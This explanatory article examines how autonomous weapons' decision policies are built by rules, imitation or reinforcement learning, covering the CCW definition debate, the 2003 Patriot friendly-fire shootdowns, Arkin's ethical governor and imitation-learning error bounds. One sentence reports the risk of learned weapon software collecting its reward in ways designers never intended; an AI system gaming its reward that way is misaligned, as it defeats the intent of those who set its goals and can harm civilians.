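# Rules, imitation and reinforcement learning in autonomous weapons: design, testing, legal review and arms control

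## What is an autonomous weapon, and what does its software decide?

An autonomous weapon system is a weapon that can identify, select and engage a target by itself once someone has activated it. Such weapons are older than modern artificial intelligence. Some definitions include landmines, and most include missile-interception systems that armed forces have had for decades. The newer question is how the software gets its behaviour. Engineers can write rules for when the weapon fires, train the software to copy the recorded choices of human operators, or have it learn by trial and error to increase a numerical score. The method determines what data the makers need and how the weapon is likely to fail, and it limits what anyone can find out about the weapon before its first use.

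Countries negotiate international limits on autonomous weapons mainly through the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), a 1980 treaty. In November 2026, its parties gave their Group of Governmental Experts two more years to develop an instrument on these weapons but did not decide whether the instrument will be legally binding, according to Anews' *UN sees progress on autonomous weapons regulation despite lack of binding treaty* (2026).

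### A definition by capability

The expert group worked for years from a draft called the rolling text. In the version of 18 December 2025 (GGE on LAWS, *Rolling text*, 2025), delegations provisionally agreed to define a lethal autonomous weapon system (LAWS) as a "functionally integrated combination" of weapons and technological components that can identify, select and engage a target without a human operator intervening in those tasks. Identifying means detecting that something matches what the weapon looks for, selecting means choosing that thing over others, and engaging means applying force to it.

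A weapon still counts as autonomous if a person sets the parameters of the target beforehand. This matters because every autonomous weapon needs such parameters. *Autonomous Weapon Systems and AI-Enabled Decision Support Systems in Military Targeting* (Blanchard and Bruun, 2025) describes these weapons as working from pre-programmed target profiles. A target profile is the set of sensor characteristics that a weapon treats as marking a target, such as a shape or a radar emission. Someone who loads a profile and switches the weapon on has specified a kind of target. That person may not know which target of that kind the weapon will hit, or when and where, according to Anews' *Why is the world struggling to regulate ‘killer robots’?* (2026).

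The group adopted its final report in September 2026, with somewhat different wording. Shortly before, the chair explained for the record how to read the definition. According to a machine-generated UN transcript, he said that the words "is capable of" apply to everything after them, and that a system's intended purpose and primary function make no difference. Delegations had proposed wording about purpose and primary function, but the group did not adopt it. So a manufacturer cannot take a weapon out of the category by calling it defensive. A system that waits for an operator's approval in one setting but not in another also seems to fall within the definition, whichever setting is normally used.

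A weapon can meet this definition without using artificial intelligence. Blanchard and Bruun note that the expert group has mostly taken a technologically neutral stance, though worry about machine learning drives much of the debate. Lundgren and Wood (2026), in *Defining Autonomous Weapon Systems*, note that the US Department of Defense's broad definition also covers purely mechanical weapons along with the most sophisticated ones. They object to this breadth, and equally to narrow definitions such as an older British one that reserved "autonomous" for systems able to understand "higher-level intent and direction". Under that definition, the UK could declare that it had no fully autonomous weapons and wanted none.

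Lundgren and Wood also warn against making learning part of the definition. A weapon that changes its own program in the field almost certainly could not go through the testing that armed forces require, so a definition that required this feature would decide the argument in advance. Their warning seems right, but from a definition based on capability, a reader learns only what a weapon can do, not how its makers got it to do so.

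### Perception and policy

The software in an autonomous weapon has two parts. The perception component turns sensor signals into an estimate of what is present, such as a small drone 900 metres away and approaching, with a confidence score. The decision policy maps that estimate to an action, which might be to engage, wait, alert someone or ignore the object. With $x$ for the signals, $s$ for the estimate and $a$ for the action, perception is a function $s = f(x)$ and the policy is a function $a = \pi(s)$. A pressure-operated landmine combines both in one mechanical part. The plate registers weight, and the policy is that enough weight sets off the charge.

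People can write either function by hand, or a computer can learn it from data. A hand-written perception component might treat any radar return within a certain range of size and speed as a drone. A learned one usually comes from supervised learning, which *Technical Risks of (Lethal) Autonomous Weapons Systems* (Colijn and Podar, 2025) defines as training on a dataset that gives the correct output, or label, for each input. A policy can be written by hand, learned from human examples or learned from reward. Two ways of making the perception component and three of making the policy give six combinations, and five of them involve machine learning. Saying that a weapon "uses AI" is therefore close to useless for telling designs apart. The phrase covers both a weapon that recognises vehicles with a neural network and then follows four lines of conditions that an officer approved, and a weapon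 whose firing behaviour nobody wrote down.

Colijn and Podar argue in a white paper that nobody can reliably control such weapons, and they want regulators to concentrate on the classification algorithm. Classification matters because a policy can only act on what perception gives it, so if the classifier mistakes a truck for a tank, the policy will treat it as a tank. But two weapons with identical classifiers can behave very differently if one fires at everything it recognises and the other holds fire whenever a friendly aircraft is in the air. A rule about classifiers would also miss several of the dangers Colijn and Podar list, such as software that collects its reward in ways its designers never wanted, because these come from how a policy learns.

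The split also shows how an autonomous weapon differs from a decision support system, which is software that informs or advises a human who then decides. Both may contain the same perception component. Blanchard and Bruun point out that a false identification in an autonomous weapon can lead directly to the use of force, whereas in a support system it does harm only if a person acts on it.

Some designs combine the two functions in a single network trained to go from raw signals to action, which may leave no intermediate judgement for anyone to inspect. Such a system still has a decision policy, but it is harder to tell whether a bad shot came from a perception error or a bad decision.

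### Three ways to make a decision policy

In a rule-based design, people write the policy as explicit conditions and actions. For example, a rule might be to engage an object if it is of a certain type, is inside a certain area, and has not answered a request to identify itself. The list of rules can be short or run to thousands of entries. Given the output of the perception component, an engineer can trace any action back to the conditions that produced it. The rules do not cover cases that their writers did not foresee, unless the writers added a default for such cases.

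Imitation learning trains a policy to reproduce the choices in recorded human demonstrations. Each record pairs a situation with what the human did in it, and training adjusts the policy to match the human choices as often as possible. The standard civilian example is a car that learns to steer from recordings of people driving. The drivers do not have to explain why they turned the wheel, which makes the method attractive for skills that experts cannot put into words, but it also means that the data does not include the drivers' reasons.

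Reinforcement learning needs no demonstrations. The software acts, usually in a simulation, and a reward function, a formula written by people, scores each outcome. Training adjusts the policy to maximize the expected total score, $\mathbb{E}\left[\sum_t r_t\right]$, where $r_t$ is the reward at step $t$. The designers choose what counts as success, and the software learns how to achieve it through training. For example, a program learning a board game may get one point for a win and nothing for a loss, and must discover which moves lead to wins.

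Engineers can combine rules, imitation and reinforcement learning in one system. A policy can start from imitation and improve by reward, and hand-written limits can surround a learned policy. A learned policy does not necessarily keep learning after deployment. Makers can train it by reward for months, then freeze it and release it as fixed software. If it does keep learning, it changes while the weapon is in service, without anyone approving a new release.

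Supervised target recognition and imitation learning are easy to confuse, partly because the simplest form of imitation learning is mathematically a form of supervised learning. They differ in their labels. A recogniser is trained on images labelled "drone" or "bird", and each label is right or wrong depending on what the object is. An imitator is trained on examples labelled "fired" or "held fire", which record what one person chose to do under particular orders. She may have held fire because a colleague had just told her by radio that a friendly drone was on its way back. If the recording leaves out the radio message, the software has only an approaching drone and an operator who did nothing. An imitator that copied the operators perfectly would also copy their mistakes, and engineers could not identify those mistakes by measuring how closely its decisions matched the operators' decisions.

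### What the law requires of whoever decides

International humanitarian law (IHL) governs conduct in armed conflict. In the December 2025 text, the GGE on LAWS provisionally agreed that IHL imposes obligations on states, parties to a conflict and individuals, "not on machines". People therefore remain bound by IHL when software takes over part of a decision to attack, and they need to know how far they can rely on the software when meeting their obligations. The same text allows the use of autonomous weapons only in line with three principles in particular.

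The rule of distinction allows attacks on combatants and military objectives, but never on civilians or civilian objects. Following it requires knowing both what something is and what its legal status is, and sensors are much better at detecting the first. The law protects a soldier who is surrendering, even though he wears the same uniform as one who is not. Recognition software that labels both men "soldier" is correct by the standard of its training data, but it misses this difference in legal status.

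Even when a target is lawful, the proportionality rule forbids an attack if the expected civilian harm would be excessive compared with the concrete military advantage anticipated. Applying the rule requires forecasting both the harm and the advantage, then comparing them without a common unit. The advantage depends on the commander's plan, which no camera can detect. A rule-based design has to base the comparison on a threshold that the rule-writers fix beforehand, an imitation-learning design on the habits of the operators who gave the demonstrations, and a reinforcement-learning design on the numbers in its reward function.

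Precautions are the practical steps that feasible care requires, such as checking the target, choosing a method and time that spare civilians, and calling off the attack if the situation turns out to be different. These steps take place over time, so whoever decides must be able to wait and to stop. Sari (2026), in *Target Selection by Autonomous Weapons Systems*, divides the duty to verify a target into gathering information, assessing its reliability, characterising the target legally, and individuating it, which means settling on a particular person or object. He argues that the duty applies to the actual person or object that the weapon will strike. Nobody knows which one that is at activation, so nobody can fully discharge the duty then. If he is right, part of the verification has to happen after the human has stepped back, when only the software can do it.

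People disagree about whether software can make the complex assessments that the law calls for. The UN human rights office has raised concerns about machines making them, Anews reported. Russia's delegate took the opposite view at a meeting to prepare the UN's Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties, saying that autonomous weapons have large advantages and can reduce harm. Both claims are about these weapons in general, and the answer probably depends on the design.

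### An example: defending a base against drones

Suppose a military base is at the edge of a town, and its commander expects attacks by small explosive drones. The base has a defense system with sensors that scan the sky and some means of bringing drones down. At dusk the commander activates the system, and until morning it engages incoming drones without anyone approving each shot.

This is an autonomous weapon system under the expert group's definition, although its purpose is purely defensive, because personnel name a class of targets, "incoming drones", and the system determines which of them to engage. The chair distinguished naming a class, which does not take a system out of the definition, from cases where personnel themselves determine a specific group of targets, such as a particular formation they have identified.

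The word "lethal" is harder to apply, since the drones have nobody on board. Delegations argued over it through 2025. One draft tied the word to the capacity to cause death to a person, according to *CCW Report, Vol. 13, No. 4* from Reaching Critical Will, a disarmament group that follows the talks. The September 2026 wording, which Lundgren and Wood quote, refers to engaging a target "in a way that results in loss of life". They object that this still covers weapons built only to hit equipment, because debris can fall on inhabited areas and kill. That breadth seems less of a defect for a base beside a town, where falling debris is the main way this system could kill a civilian.

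In this case, distinction means telling an attacking drone from a journalist's drone, a delivery drone or a rescue helicopter. Proportionality means weighing the damage the incoming drone would do to the base against the damage its wreckage would do to the houses below. Precautions mean the system should be able to wait a few seconds if the wreckage would then land in a field, and to stop if the object turns away.

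All three designs need a perception component that can tell these objects apart, and if that component is learned, it needs labelled examples of each. The makers of the three designs otherwise need quite different things.

To write a rule-based policy, developers need people who can say in advance what should happen, such as what counts as incoming, what to do about a drone that doesn't answer, and whether being above the town changes anything. They don't need recordings of past engagements, but they do need officers, lawyers and engineers to agree on each rule, and the patience to look for cases that no rule covers.

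To train the software by imitation, the makers need recordings of operators defending bases, including everything the operators knew and did at the time. Recordings of nights when an operator correctly held fire matter as much as recordings of attacks. Someone must also decide whose judgement is worth copying. If only one unit kept its recordings, the makers can easily end up copying that unit's judgement without having decided to.

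To use reinforcement learning, the developers need a simulation of the airspace over a town, with drones, birds and civilian aircraft, realistic enough that what the software learns there also works in the real world. They also need a reward function that assigns a number to each outcome, such as a drone stopped, a fuel store lost, a rescue helicopter hit or a roof damaged by debris. Training cannot run without these relative values, even though an officer might well refuse to state them aloud.

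### Two meanings of "verification"

Engineers and diplomats both say that an autonomous weapon needs verification, and they mean different things. Technical verification is showing that a system meets its specification, by proof, analysis or test. The December 2025 text points this way when it calls on states to conduct testing and evaluation, including realistic simulations of use. The final report is thinner on the qualities such tests would look for: Human Rights Watch's *UN Talks on Killer Robots ends with Calls for Negotiations Growing* (2026) lists predictability and reliability among the references that delegations removed. Treaty verification is checking that another state keeps an arms control commitment. (Sari's duty to verify a target is a third use of the word, and concerns a single attack.)

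The owner of the base-defence system can open its software, replay thousands of simulated nights and compare the results with the specification. A foreign inspector has no such access by default, and some states intend to keep it that way. At the September session, according to the UN transcript, Türkiye said that nothing in the final report should be read as requiring anyone to share source code or training data. Without those, an inspector would see only some sensors and a launcher, which would look the same whether the software followed written rules or used a network trained by reinforcement learning.

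## How does a rule-based weapon decide, and where do its rules fail?

Of the three designs, a rule-based one is the easiest to inspect, at least for people with access to its software. Some of its conditions trigger an engagement, some forbid one, and some defer the decision until the sensors have looked again. A toy policy for the base at the edge of a town could have four lines:

1. If the object has given a friendly reply, hold fire.
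2. If the identification is less than 90% certain, or if the wreckage would fall on houses and there is time to wait, look again.
3. If the object is a drone, is inside the defended area and is approaching, engage it.
4. In every other case, hold fire and alert an operator.

The software starts at the top and stops at the first line that applies, so the order matters. A friendly drone on its way home satisfies both line 1 and line 3, and if the writers had swapped the two, the system would shoot it down. Line 4, the default, is to hold fire, which spares a stray helicopter but lets through any attacker that the writers failed to describe. Somebody also chose the 90% threshold. An object at 89.9% gets a second look and one at 90.1% may get shot at, although no human observer would see a difference between them.

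Public descriptions of older weapons fit this pattern. *Warfare* (2026), an encyclopedia entry on autonomous weapons, describes Israel's Iron Dome as identifying an object by radar and then deciding, from features such as its direction and speed, whether it is a viable target. Boulanin and Verbruggen (2017), in *Mapping the Development of Autonomy in Weapon Systems*, found that most weapons able to acquire and engage targets by themselves were defensive, and that armed forces meant them to fire autonomously only when people would have too little time to respond. The one offensive type they found was the loitering weapon, which circles over an area until it detects a target. People set the area, the loitering time and the category of target beforehand. A loitering weapon that seeks radars decides by checking whether a signal matches the target profile of a certain kind of radar. This rule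 is easy to write because a working radar emits a distinctive signal, but it does not check who is near the antenna.

Rules that suit one setting may not suit another. Patriot, the US Army's main air and missile defence system, has a semi-automatic mode, in which it fires only if an operator authorises it, and an automatic mode, in which it fires unless an operator stops it. In *Patriot Wars*, Hawley (2017), a psychologist who worked on the system for decades, recalls one of the manufacturer's engineers telling him that colleagues had adapted the logic of the automatic mode from Safeguard. That 1970s system was designed to intercept the first salvo of a nuclear war at the edge of space, where no airliners or returning fighters fly. Patriot guards lower and far more crowded airspace, and Hawley considered its rules "brittle" there, meaning that they could not reliably handle unusual or ambiguous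 situations.

### What people can check in a set of rules

The main advantage of written rules is that people other than the programmers can read them. A lawyer can ask why the threshold is 90%, and a pilot can point out that the equipment that sends friendly replies sometimes breaks. They can raise these problems before anyone gets hurt. The engineers can then change only the disputed line, provided they check how the change affects the lines below it.

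Written rules also help investigators after a shot. Any software can keep a log, but a rule-based weapon's log also contains the reason for the shot, because it lists the conditions that were satisfied. This record does not depend on anyone's willingness to report. *Warfare* cites research suggesting that up to 45% of soldiers and 60% of Marines would not report a comrade who had injured or killed an innocent person.

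Rules also permit mathematical proof. In the toy policy, let $F$ mean that the estimate includes a friendly reply, $W$ that there is a reason to wait, and $D$ that the estimate shows an approaching drone inside the defended area. Then

$$\pi(s) = \text{engage} \iff \neg F \wedge \neg W \wedge D .$$

The policy therefore never engages an object when $F$ is true, for any possible estimate $s$. Statistical testing cannot guarantee this, because a test covers only the cases that someone ran. A person can do the proof on paper when the list of conditions is short, and engineers can use software that searches for a counterexample when it is long.

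The proof covers only the rules as written and the property as stated, so it doesn't cover any property that nobody thought to state. It is also about the software's records, which match the actual aircraft only if the perception component works. $\neg F$ means only that the software has recorded no friendly reply. The object may not be hostile, and may even have sent a reply that the software didn't record.

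A proof also applies to a model of the program, and the running program can behave differently. In 1991 a Patriot battery failed to intercept an Iraqi missile that hit a US barracks at Dhahran, Saudi Arabia, and killed 28 soldiers. Army investigators traced the failure to a timing error that made the computer track incoming missiles less precisely during long, continuous operation. A proof that treated the clock as exact would not have revealed this error. *Machine Failing* (2024), a study of software in military accidents, reports that technical specialists had already found the error and written a patch, but gave it low priority because they doubted that operators would run the computer for so long without restarting it.

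### The Patriot shootdowns of 2003

On the night of 22 March 2003, early in the Iraq war, a Patriot battery in Kuwait shot down a British Tornado returning to its base, killing both crew members. The UK Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR Mk4A ZG710* (2004), the most detailed public account of the inquiry, summarises the findings of a Royal Air Force board.

The Patriot software had classified the Tornado as an anti-radiation missile, a weapon that homes in on radars, because the aircraft's flight profile and other characteristics met the programmed criteria when it began its descent. One criterion was the lack of a reply to an "identification friend or foe" (IFF) query, a coded radio signal that a friendly aircraft's transponder should answer automatically. The criteria were "very broad" because their writers had based them on the many anti-radiation missiles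 available worldwide.

The battery's crew saw a symbol for an anti-radiation missile coming straight at them. According to MIT Technology Review, the control station displays the computers' conclusions as icons. The system sent the object an IFF query and got no reply. A missing reply was already one of the criteria for assigning the symbol, so the crew had hardly any independent evidence, though the lack of a reply may have looked like confirmation.

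The crew also had little chance of getting more information. The battery's communications equipment was still on its way from the United States, so they could reach their headquarters only by radio relay through a neighbouring battery and could not see the wider air picture. They did not have the codes for the unencrypted IFF mode that all coalition aircraft were using. The battery's encrypted mode worked, but the Tornado's transponder had a fault, probably a power failure, that the aircrew did not know about.

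The board put the time available for the decision at about one minute. *Looking Back at 20 Years of MANPRINT on Patriot* (Hawley, 2007) gives less than ten seconds. The board's figure seems more reliable, because its members had the aircraft's data recorder and witness statements from both countries, while Hawley mentions his figure only in passing.

The immediate cause, the board concluded, was the Patriot missile, and it listed a whole series of contributory factors. The classification criteria should have been "much tauter" and based on the known threat from Iraq. The rules of engagement were not robust enough to protect a misclassified friendly aircraft. The Army had trained crews to react quickly, engage early and trust the system. Had this crew waited, the system would probably have reclassified the Tornado as its flight path changed. The board also blamed the missing codes, the faulty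 transponder, the battery's isolation, flight routes that took no account of where the Patriots were, and misleading instructions for flying without IFF. (Its phrase "autonomous operation" refers to the isolation. A human crew decided to launch.)

US Central Command put more weight on the transponder. *Probe Says Tornado Jet Downed in 'Perceived Self-Defense'* (2004) reports that the command's investigators found the crew had followed existing procedures and rules of engagement. The British board agreed that the crew had followed the rules, but objected that following them correctly had led to the shot.

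The second shootdown came closer to an autonomous engagement. After the loss of the Tornado, Hawley writes, commanders put launchers on standby so that batteries could stay in automatic mode without firing at once. Then electromagnetic interference produced a false ballistic missile track. An officer at battalion level ordered "Bring your launchers to ready", intending only that the batteries prepare. Because they were in automatic mode, the first available launcher fired. The missile destroyed a US Navy F/A-18 and killed its pilot. The commanders had in effect added a condition to the policy, "launcher ready", and the officer satisfied it without realising that no other condition was left.

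These cases were two of the 11 Patriot engagements by US units in that campaign. The Defense Science Board (2005), which advises the US Secretary of Defense, judged Patriot's missile defence a substantial success because it engaged all nine ballistic missiles that threatened the areas it was defending. The board also explained that the same rules were dangerous to friendly aircraft because coalition aircraft flew some 41,000 sorties in the same 30 days, more than 4,000 for every enemy missile. If the rules misclassified only one sortie in 10,000, they would still produce about four false alarms alongside nine real ones, so almost a third of all alarms would be false. The board thought a largely automatic protocol made sense for heavy missile attacks but not for a sky full of friendly aircraft.

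Hawley reports that operational tests had shown before the friendly-fire incidents of 2003 that Patriot sometimes misclassified aircraft, but software upgrades did not fully fix the problem and the information never reached operator training. The Army assumed that operators would compensate and did not test whether they could. It later tested software meant to correct many of the 2003 deficiencies, but similar friendly-fire incidents were still all too frequent in the test, and Hawley saw many of the same human performance problems. People can read and correct rules, but in this case they knew about the problem for years and did too little about it, which somewhat weakens the case for rules.

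### Cases that nobody wrote down

The criteria that matched the Tornado were broad because their writers tried to cover every missile they knew of. Writers who instead describe each situation precisely soon have too many situations to review. If a policy depends on 20 yes-or-no conditions, there are $2^{20} = 1{,}048{,}576$ combinations of answers. A reviewer who judged one combination a minute, eight hours a day, would need almost 2,200 working days.

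Nobody writes a policy that way, because a single rule can cover many combinations at once. A rule that mentions three of the 20 conditions applies whatever the other 17 are, so it covers $2^{17} = 131{,}072$ situations. Whoever wrote it probably had a handful of them in mind. The rule prescribes the same action for the rest because it leaves out whatever makes them different.

A computer can quickly check whether each of the million combinations leads to exactly one action, which lets engineers find gaps and contradictions. They can find wrong actions this way only if someone first decides what the right action would be in each case. Many combinations can never occur, which leaves fewer to check. But if the decision depends on two successive readings of the same 20 conditions, there are $2^{40}$ combinations, or about 1.1 trillion.

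The enumeration also covers only the conditions on the list, which may leave out a fact that matters. Laura Nolan, a software engineer and member of the Campaign to Stop Killer Robots, raised a similar objection in evidence to a House of Lords committee, reported in Computer Weekly's *Autonomous weapons systems defy rigid attempts at arms control*. She said that designers have to script what the weapon should do in each context, and that commanders have to anticipate the effects of an attack they do not fully control.

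Two of the article's examples seem similar but involve different failures. The weapon may mistake a civilian with a shovel for a fighter with a rifle, a perception error that a better sensor might fix. When a farmer carries a rifle to protect himself, the weapon perceives the rifle correctly, but its policy fails because it has no condition for why he is carrying it. Adding one would help only if some sensor could detect his reasons.

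Developers could find more of these cases by consulting the people who will use the weapon earlier in its development. *Machine Failing* argues that US military software usually passes through fixed stages from requirements to deployment, with operators commenting near the end, when changes are expensive. It also acknowledges that even closely involved operators cannot anticipate every scenario.

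### Arkin's ethical governor

Ronald Arkin, a roboticist at the Georgia Institute of Technology, made the best-known attempt to write the laws of war into a weapon's rules. In 2009 he and two colleagues presented a prototype of an "ethical governor", named after the device that keeps a steam engine within safe limits. When the rest of the robot's software generates a possible attack, the governor either allows or blocks it. In principle it could check the output of any kind of policy, including a learned one.

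The governor contains two sets of written constraints. Prohibitions come from the laws of war or from the rules of engagement for a mission. Obligations come from the rules of engagement and state when the mission requires force. An attack can go ahead only if it violates no prohibition and satisfies at least one obligation:

$$\text{permitted} \iff \Big(\text{no } c \in C_{\text{forbid}} \text{ applies}\Big) \wedge \Big(\text{some } c \in C_{\text{oblige}} \text{ applies}\Big).$$

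The robot therefore attacks only if the target is lawful and someone has specified in writing that the mission calls for attacking it. If an attack passes both checks, the software compares the expected harm to civilians with the target's military importance.

Arkin's group demonstrated the prototype in a simulator with an unmanned aircraft. For the test, the aircraft's underlying software proposed attacking every enemy it identified. In one scenario, enemy soldiers were attending a funeral in a cemetery. The governor blocked the attack because a rule prohibited engaging targets near cultural landmarks, and it reported which rule had applied. In the other, an enemy convoy was close to a hospital, an apartment building and a taxi. The governor found a way to attack without damaging either building and allowed it, although people in the taxi might die.

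So software can apply encoded prohibitions before a weapon fires and identify which one stopped it. But the designers wrote these scenarios, and the runs did not measure how often the governor would be right in the field. The cemetery case also shows how much interpretation goes into a rule. The legal text that the group cited forbids attacks on cultural property, while the encoded rule forbids attacks on targets near such property. That is a different and in some ways stricter requirement, and someone has to decide what counts as near. The same rule would not have protected the funeral party on the road to the cemetery.

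The governor depends on accurate perception as much as Patriot does. Arkin and his colleagues called accurate target discrimination a major assumption of their research. They believed it would eventually be possible, and that in the meantime the governor would withhold fire whenever certainty was below a threshold set for the mission. The robot could then try to gather more information. This protects against doubts that the perception component registers, but not against a confident mistake like Patriot's, when the Tornado met every criterion for a missile.

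Arkin also planned for people to check decisions afterwards. He told the science writer Hyman that a message would go to military lawyers for review, which he hoped would discourage soldiers from engaging targets illegally. He did not know whether the Defense Department meant to use the system. He told Weng in an interview that he wanted the architecture to be general, and that his group had already developed a version for health care to help with the relationship between a patient and a caregiver.

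### Why proportionality resists fixed conditions

A ban on attacking hospitals translates fairly well into a rule if the map is accurate. Proportionality is harder to turn into a rule because the military advantage changes from one attack to the next. Arkin's group used a table that scored the military necessity of a target from 1 to 5, sorted the expected collateral damage into none, low, medium and high, and marked each combination as permissible or forbidden.

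The group stressed that the entries were hypothetical, so it would be unfair to criticise them as law, but the form of the table is open to criticism. At a necessity of 1, only attacks without collateral damage were permissible. At 5, every level of collateral damage was permissible, so no amount of civilian harm counted as excessive for the most important targets. A finer table would still need a top row and fixed boundaries between the categories.

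It would also need someone to keep the necessity scores up to date. Destroying a bridge may be worth a great deal at noon and almost nothing at three o'clock, once the enemy has crossed it. Boulanin and Verbruggen say autonomy depends on whether developers can state the task as a mathematical problem with a solution, and whether they can map or model the environment in advance. The value of a bridge to a commander's plan often meets neither condition, whereas distance to a hospital can meet both.

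A reasonable defence of the table is that it puts on paper a comparison that human commanders otherwise make in their heads, where nobody can inspect it. A commander could review the scores before each mission, which would leave the judgement with a person until the weapon is activated. That review would not help with facts that turn up later, such as the taxi beside the convoy. A lawyer could read the table beforehand and object that "low" collateral damage should never include a death, but she would have to decide for every taxi at once, without knowing who was in any of them or what the attack was meant to achieve.

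## What does a weapon learn when it copies human decisions?

An officer who could not fill in a proportionality table may still decide well whether to attack when she sees a taxi beside a convoy. Imitation learning is meant to capture that ability from examples of her decisions, without requiring her to explain them.

The simplest version is behavioural cloning, which treats the problem as supervised learning. Each training example is a pair $(s_i, a_i)$, consisting of the situation as the sensors recorded it and the action the human took. The policy gives each possible action a probability, written $\pi(a \mid s)$, and training looks for the policy that makes the recorded actions most probable. Lazzati, Stachowicz and colleagues (2026), in *Why Does Action Chunking Improve Behavioral Cloning Performance in Robotic Control?*, give the objective for robots in essentially this form:

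$$\hat{\pi} = \arg\max_{\pi} \sum_{i=1}^{n} \log \pi(a_i \mid s_i).$$

Suppose the recordings from the base contain ten nearly identical approaches by a small drone, and the operators fired in seven of them. If the policy fires with probability $p$, these examples contribute $7\log p + 3\log(1-p)$ to the log-likelihood, which is highest at $p = 0.7$. The trained policy therefore reproduces the operators' disagreement. The formula has no term for whether firing was right or what happened afterwards.

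Cloning is attractive because nobody has to write down a rule or a reward. Foster, Block and Misra (2024) note in *Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?* that people can often demonstrate a task such as grasping an object easily, while designing a reward function that produces the same behaviour can be hard. Cloning also needs no trial and error, so no half-trained policy has to act in the world. At the base, officers and lawyers would not have to agree on a threshold like the 90% in the toy policy, because the operators' decisions already imply one. But nobody can look up or object to a threshold that was never stated.

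### How small errors grow

Ordinary supervised learning assumes that the examples a system meets in use resemble those it trained on. A policy can break this assumption because its actions affect what it sees next. A car trained on recordings of good drivers may steer slightly too far to the right and end up near the kerb. Good drivers are seldom there, so the recordings contain little about how to get back, and the car's next error is likely to be worse. This is a case of distribution shift, a difference between the conditions in the training or test data and those met in use, and here the policy itself causes it.

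Ross and Bagnell (2010), in *Efficient Reductions for Imitation Learning*, worked out how bad this can get. Let $\varepsilon$ be the average rate at which the copy departs from the expert in situations that the expert reaches, let $T$ be the number of steps, and let each step cost between 0 and 1. If $J$ is the expected total cost and $\pi^*$ is the expert's policy, then

$$J(\hat{\pi}) \le J(\pi^*) + T^2\varepsilon .$$

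With $\varepsilon = 0.001$ and $T = 100$, the extra cost can reach 10. One error per thousand steps is an average of 0.1 errors per 100-step run. In the worst case, every error occurs at the first step, so one run in ten goes wrong there and stays wrong for all 100 steps, giving an extra cost of $0.1 \times 100 = 10$. If each error affected only the step on which it occurred, the extra cost would be $0.1 \times 1 = 0.1$.

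Ross, Gordon and Bagnell (2010), in *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning*, proposed a method called DAgger to get closer to the lower figure by keeping the expert involved. The learner acts, the expert says what she would have done in each situation it reached, and the engineers add her answers to the data and train again. After several rounds, the data also covers situations that only the learner's mistakes lead to. If $\varepsilon$ is now the error rate in the situations the learner reaches, the extra penalty is at most $uT\varepsilon$, where $u$ is the most that one wrong action can add to the total penalty if the expert takes over right afterwards. With $u = 1$, the same numbers give 0.1.

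For weapons, a lot depends on $u$. It stays small in driving because a driver can steer back to the middle of the lane, but it can be large for a weapon because an operator who takes over after the software has shot down a rescue helicopter cannot undo it. In the worst case $u$ grows in proportion to $T$, and the guarantee is then no better than for plain copying, as Ross and colleagues acknowledge. The method also requires letting a half-trained policy act, which for a weapon means using a simulator or a firing range.

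The length of the task matters too. A system that makes one decision to fire has $T = 1$, so $T^2\varepsilon$ and $T\varepsilon$ are equal. Compounding errors are a bigger worry for a loitering weapon that steers itself for an hour. They could also affect the base if the software fires too early at the first drones of a swarm and then has too few interceptors for the rest, a situation the recorded operators never got into.

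### When the growth is quadratic

The quadratic bound is a worst case, and since 2024 theorists have worked out more exactly when it applies. Foster and colleagues proved that the gap in performance between the copy and the expert grows only in proportion to $T$ if the expert always does the same thing in the same situation, the software can represent the expert's policy and uses one policy for all time steps, and training uses the logarithmic objective above. The logarithms for a run add up to the log-probability of all the expert's choices in it, so a good fit limits the chance that the copy departs from the expert at any point in the run. If that chance is $\delta$, the gap is at most $\delta T$. The team's experiments with a simulated walking robot and an Atari game agreed with the theory, though the experts were trained programs rather than people.

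Human operators are unlikely to meet these conditions. They disagree with one another, and the same person may decide differently from one night to the next. Foster and colleagues showed that quadratic growth cannot in general be avoided when experts vary in this way.

Operators also act on information that the software does not receive. Rohatgi, Block and colleagues (2025), in *Computational-Statistical Tradeoffs at the Next-Token Prediction Barrier*, studied what happens when no available policy matches the expert exactly, for example because the expert had information that the learner lacks, as did the operator who held fire because of a radio message. Even if one available policy comes very close to the expert, standard training can produce a different one whose error grows with the length of the task. *To Distill or Decide?* (2025) reports a similar pattern in simulations where the learner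 received only part of the information about the situation. The errors of plain cloning grew strongly with task length, and the paper suggests that the mismatch may be a more fundamental cause than a shortage of data. If so, recording more nights at the base would not solve the problem as long as the recordings leave out the radio messages.

Errors can be even worse when actions lie on a continuous scale, such as a steering angle. Simchowitz, Pfrommer and Jadbabaie (2025), in *The Pitfalls of Imitation Learning when Actions are Continuous*, proved that a simple, smooth copy can have errors that grow exponentially with $T$, even in a system that damps small disturbances. One workaround is to round the angles to a fixed set of values, but *Understanding Behavior Cloning with Action Quantization* (2026) shows that rounding adds its own error, which no amount of data removes. Sufficiently varied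 demonstrations avoid the exponential growth. Zhang, Pfrommer and colleagues (2025), in *Action Chunking and Exploratory Data Collection Yield Exponential Improvements in Behavior Cloning*, recommend deliberately disturbing the expert during some of the recordings, so that the data include recoveries.

Human timing also makes decisions harder to copy. Across 90 simulated tasks for a robot arm, Lazzati and colleagues could best predict a person's action from what the camera had recorded ten steps earlier, probably in part because people take time to react. Training data that match each shot to the radar picture at the moment of firing may therefore use the wrong picture.

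Engineers can also train a copy to avoid unfamiliar situations. Ford, Gardner and colleagues (2024) did this in *Continuous Mean-Zero Disagreement-Regularized Imitation Learning (CMZ-DRIL)*, a Johns Hopkins Applied Physics Laboratory project partly funded by a US defence testing programme. They trained several imitators on the same few demonstrations and treated disagreement among them as a sign that a situation was unfamiliar. A policy that learned to stay where the imitators agreed did better than plain cloning in a navigation task and with two simulated robots. However, agreement shows only that the demonstrations are consistent, so if they all contain the same mistake, the imitators will agree on it.

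### A drone pilot with three hours of training data

Skydio, a US drone maker, ran into a different problem around 2019, when it trained a neural network to fly a camera drone past obstacles while filming someone. The network learned from three hours of logged flight by the motion planner, the program that already flew the company's drones. Plain imitation worked in easy scenes but did poorly in difficult ones. Skydio explained that many paths through open air lead to a good film, so the planner's exact path carries little information, yet imitation penalises every departure from it. The few moments when a wrong turn meant hitting a tree had little effect on training, because they were outnumbered by moments when a different turn made no difference.

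The engineers changed how they weighted errors, giving a small penalty to a deviation in open space and a large one to a deviation that led towards an obstacle or lost sight of the person. They could do this because their expert was software, so they could calculate what it was optimising for as well as what it did. Skydio reports that the new pilot generalised well from little data but was not yet better than the planner it had learned from. The company's post gives no figures for either claim.

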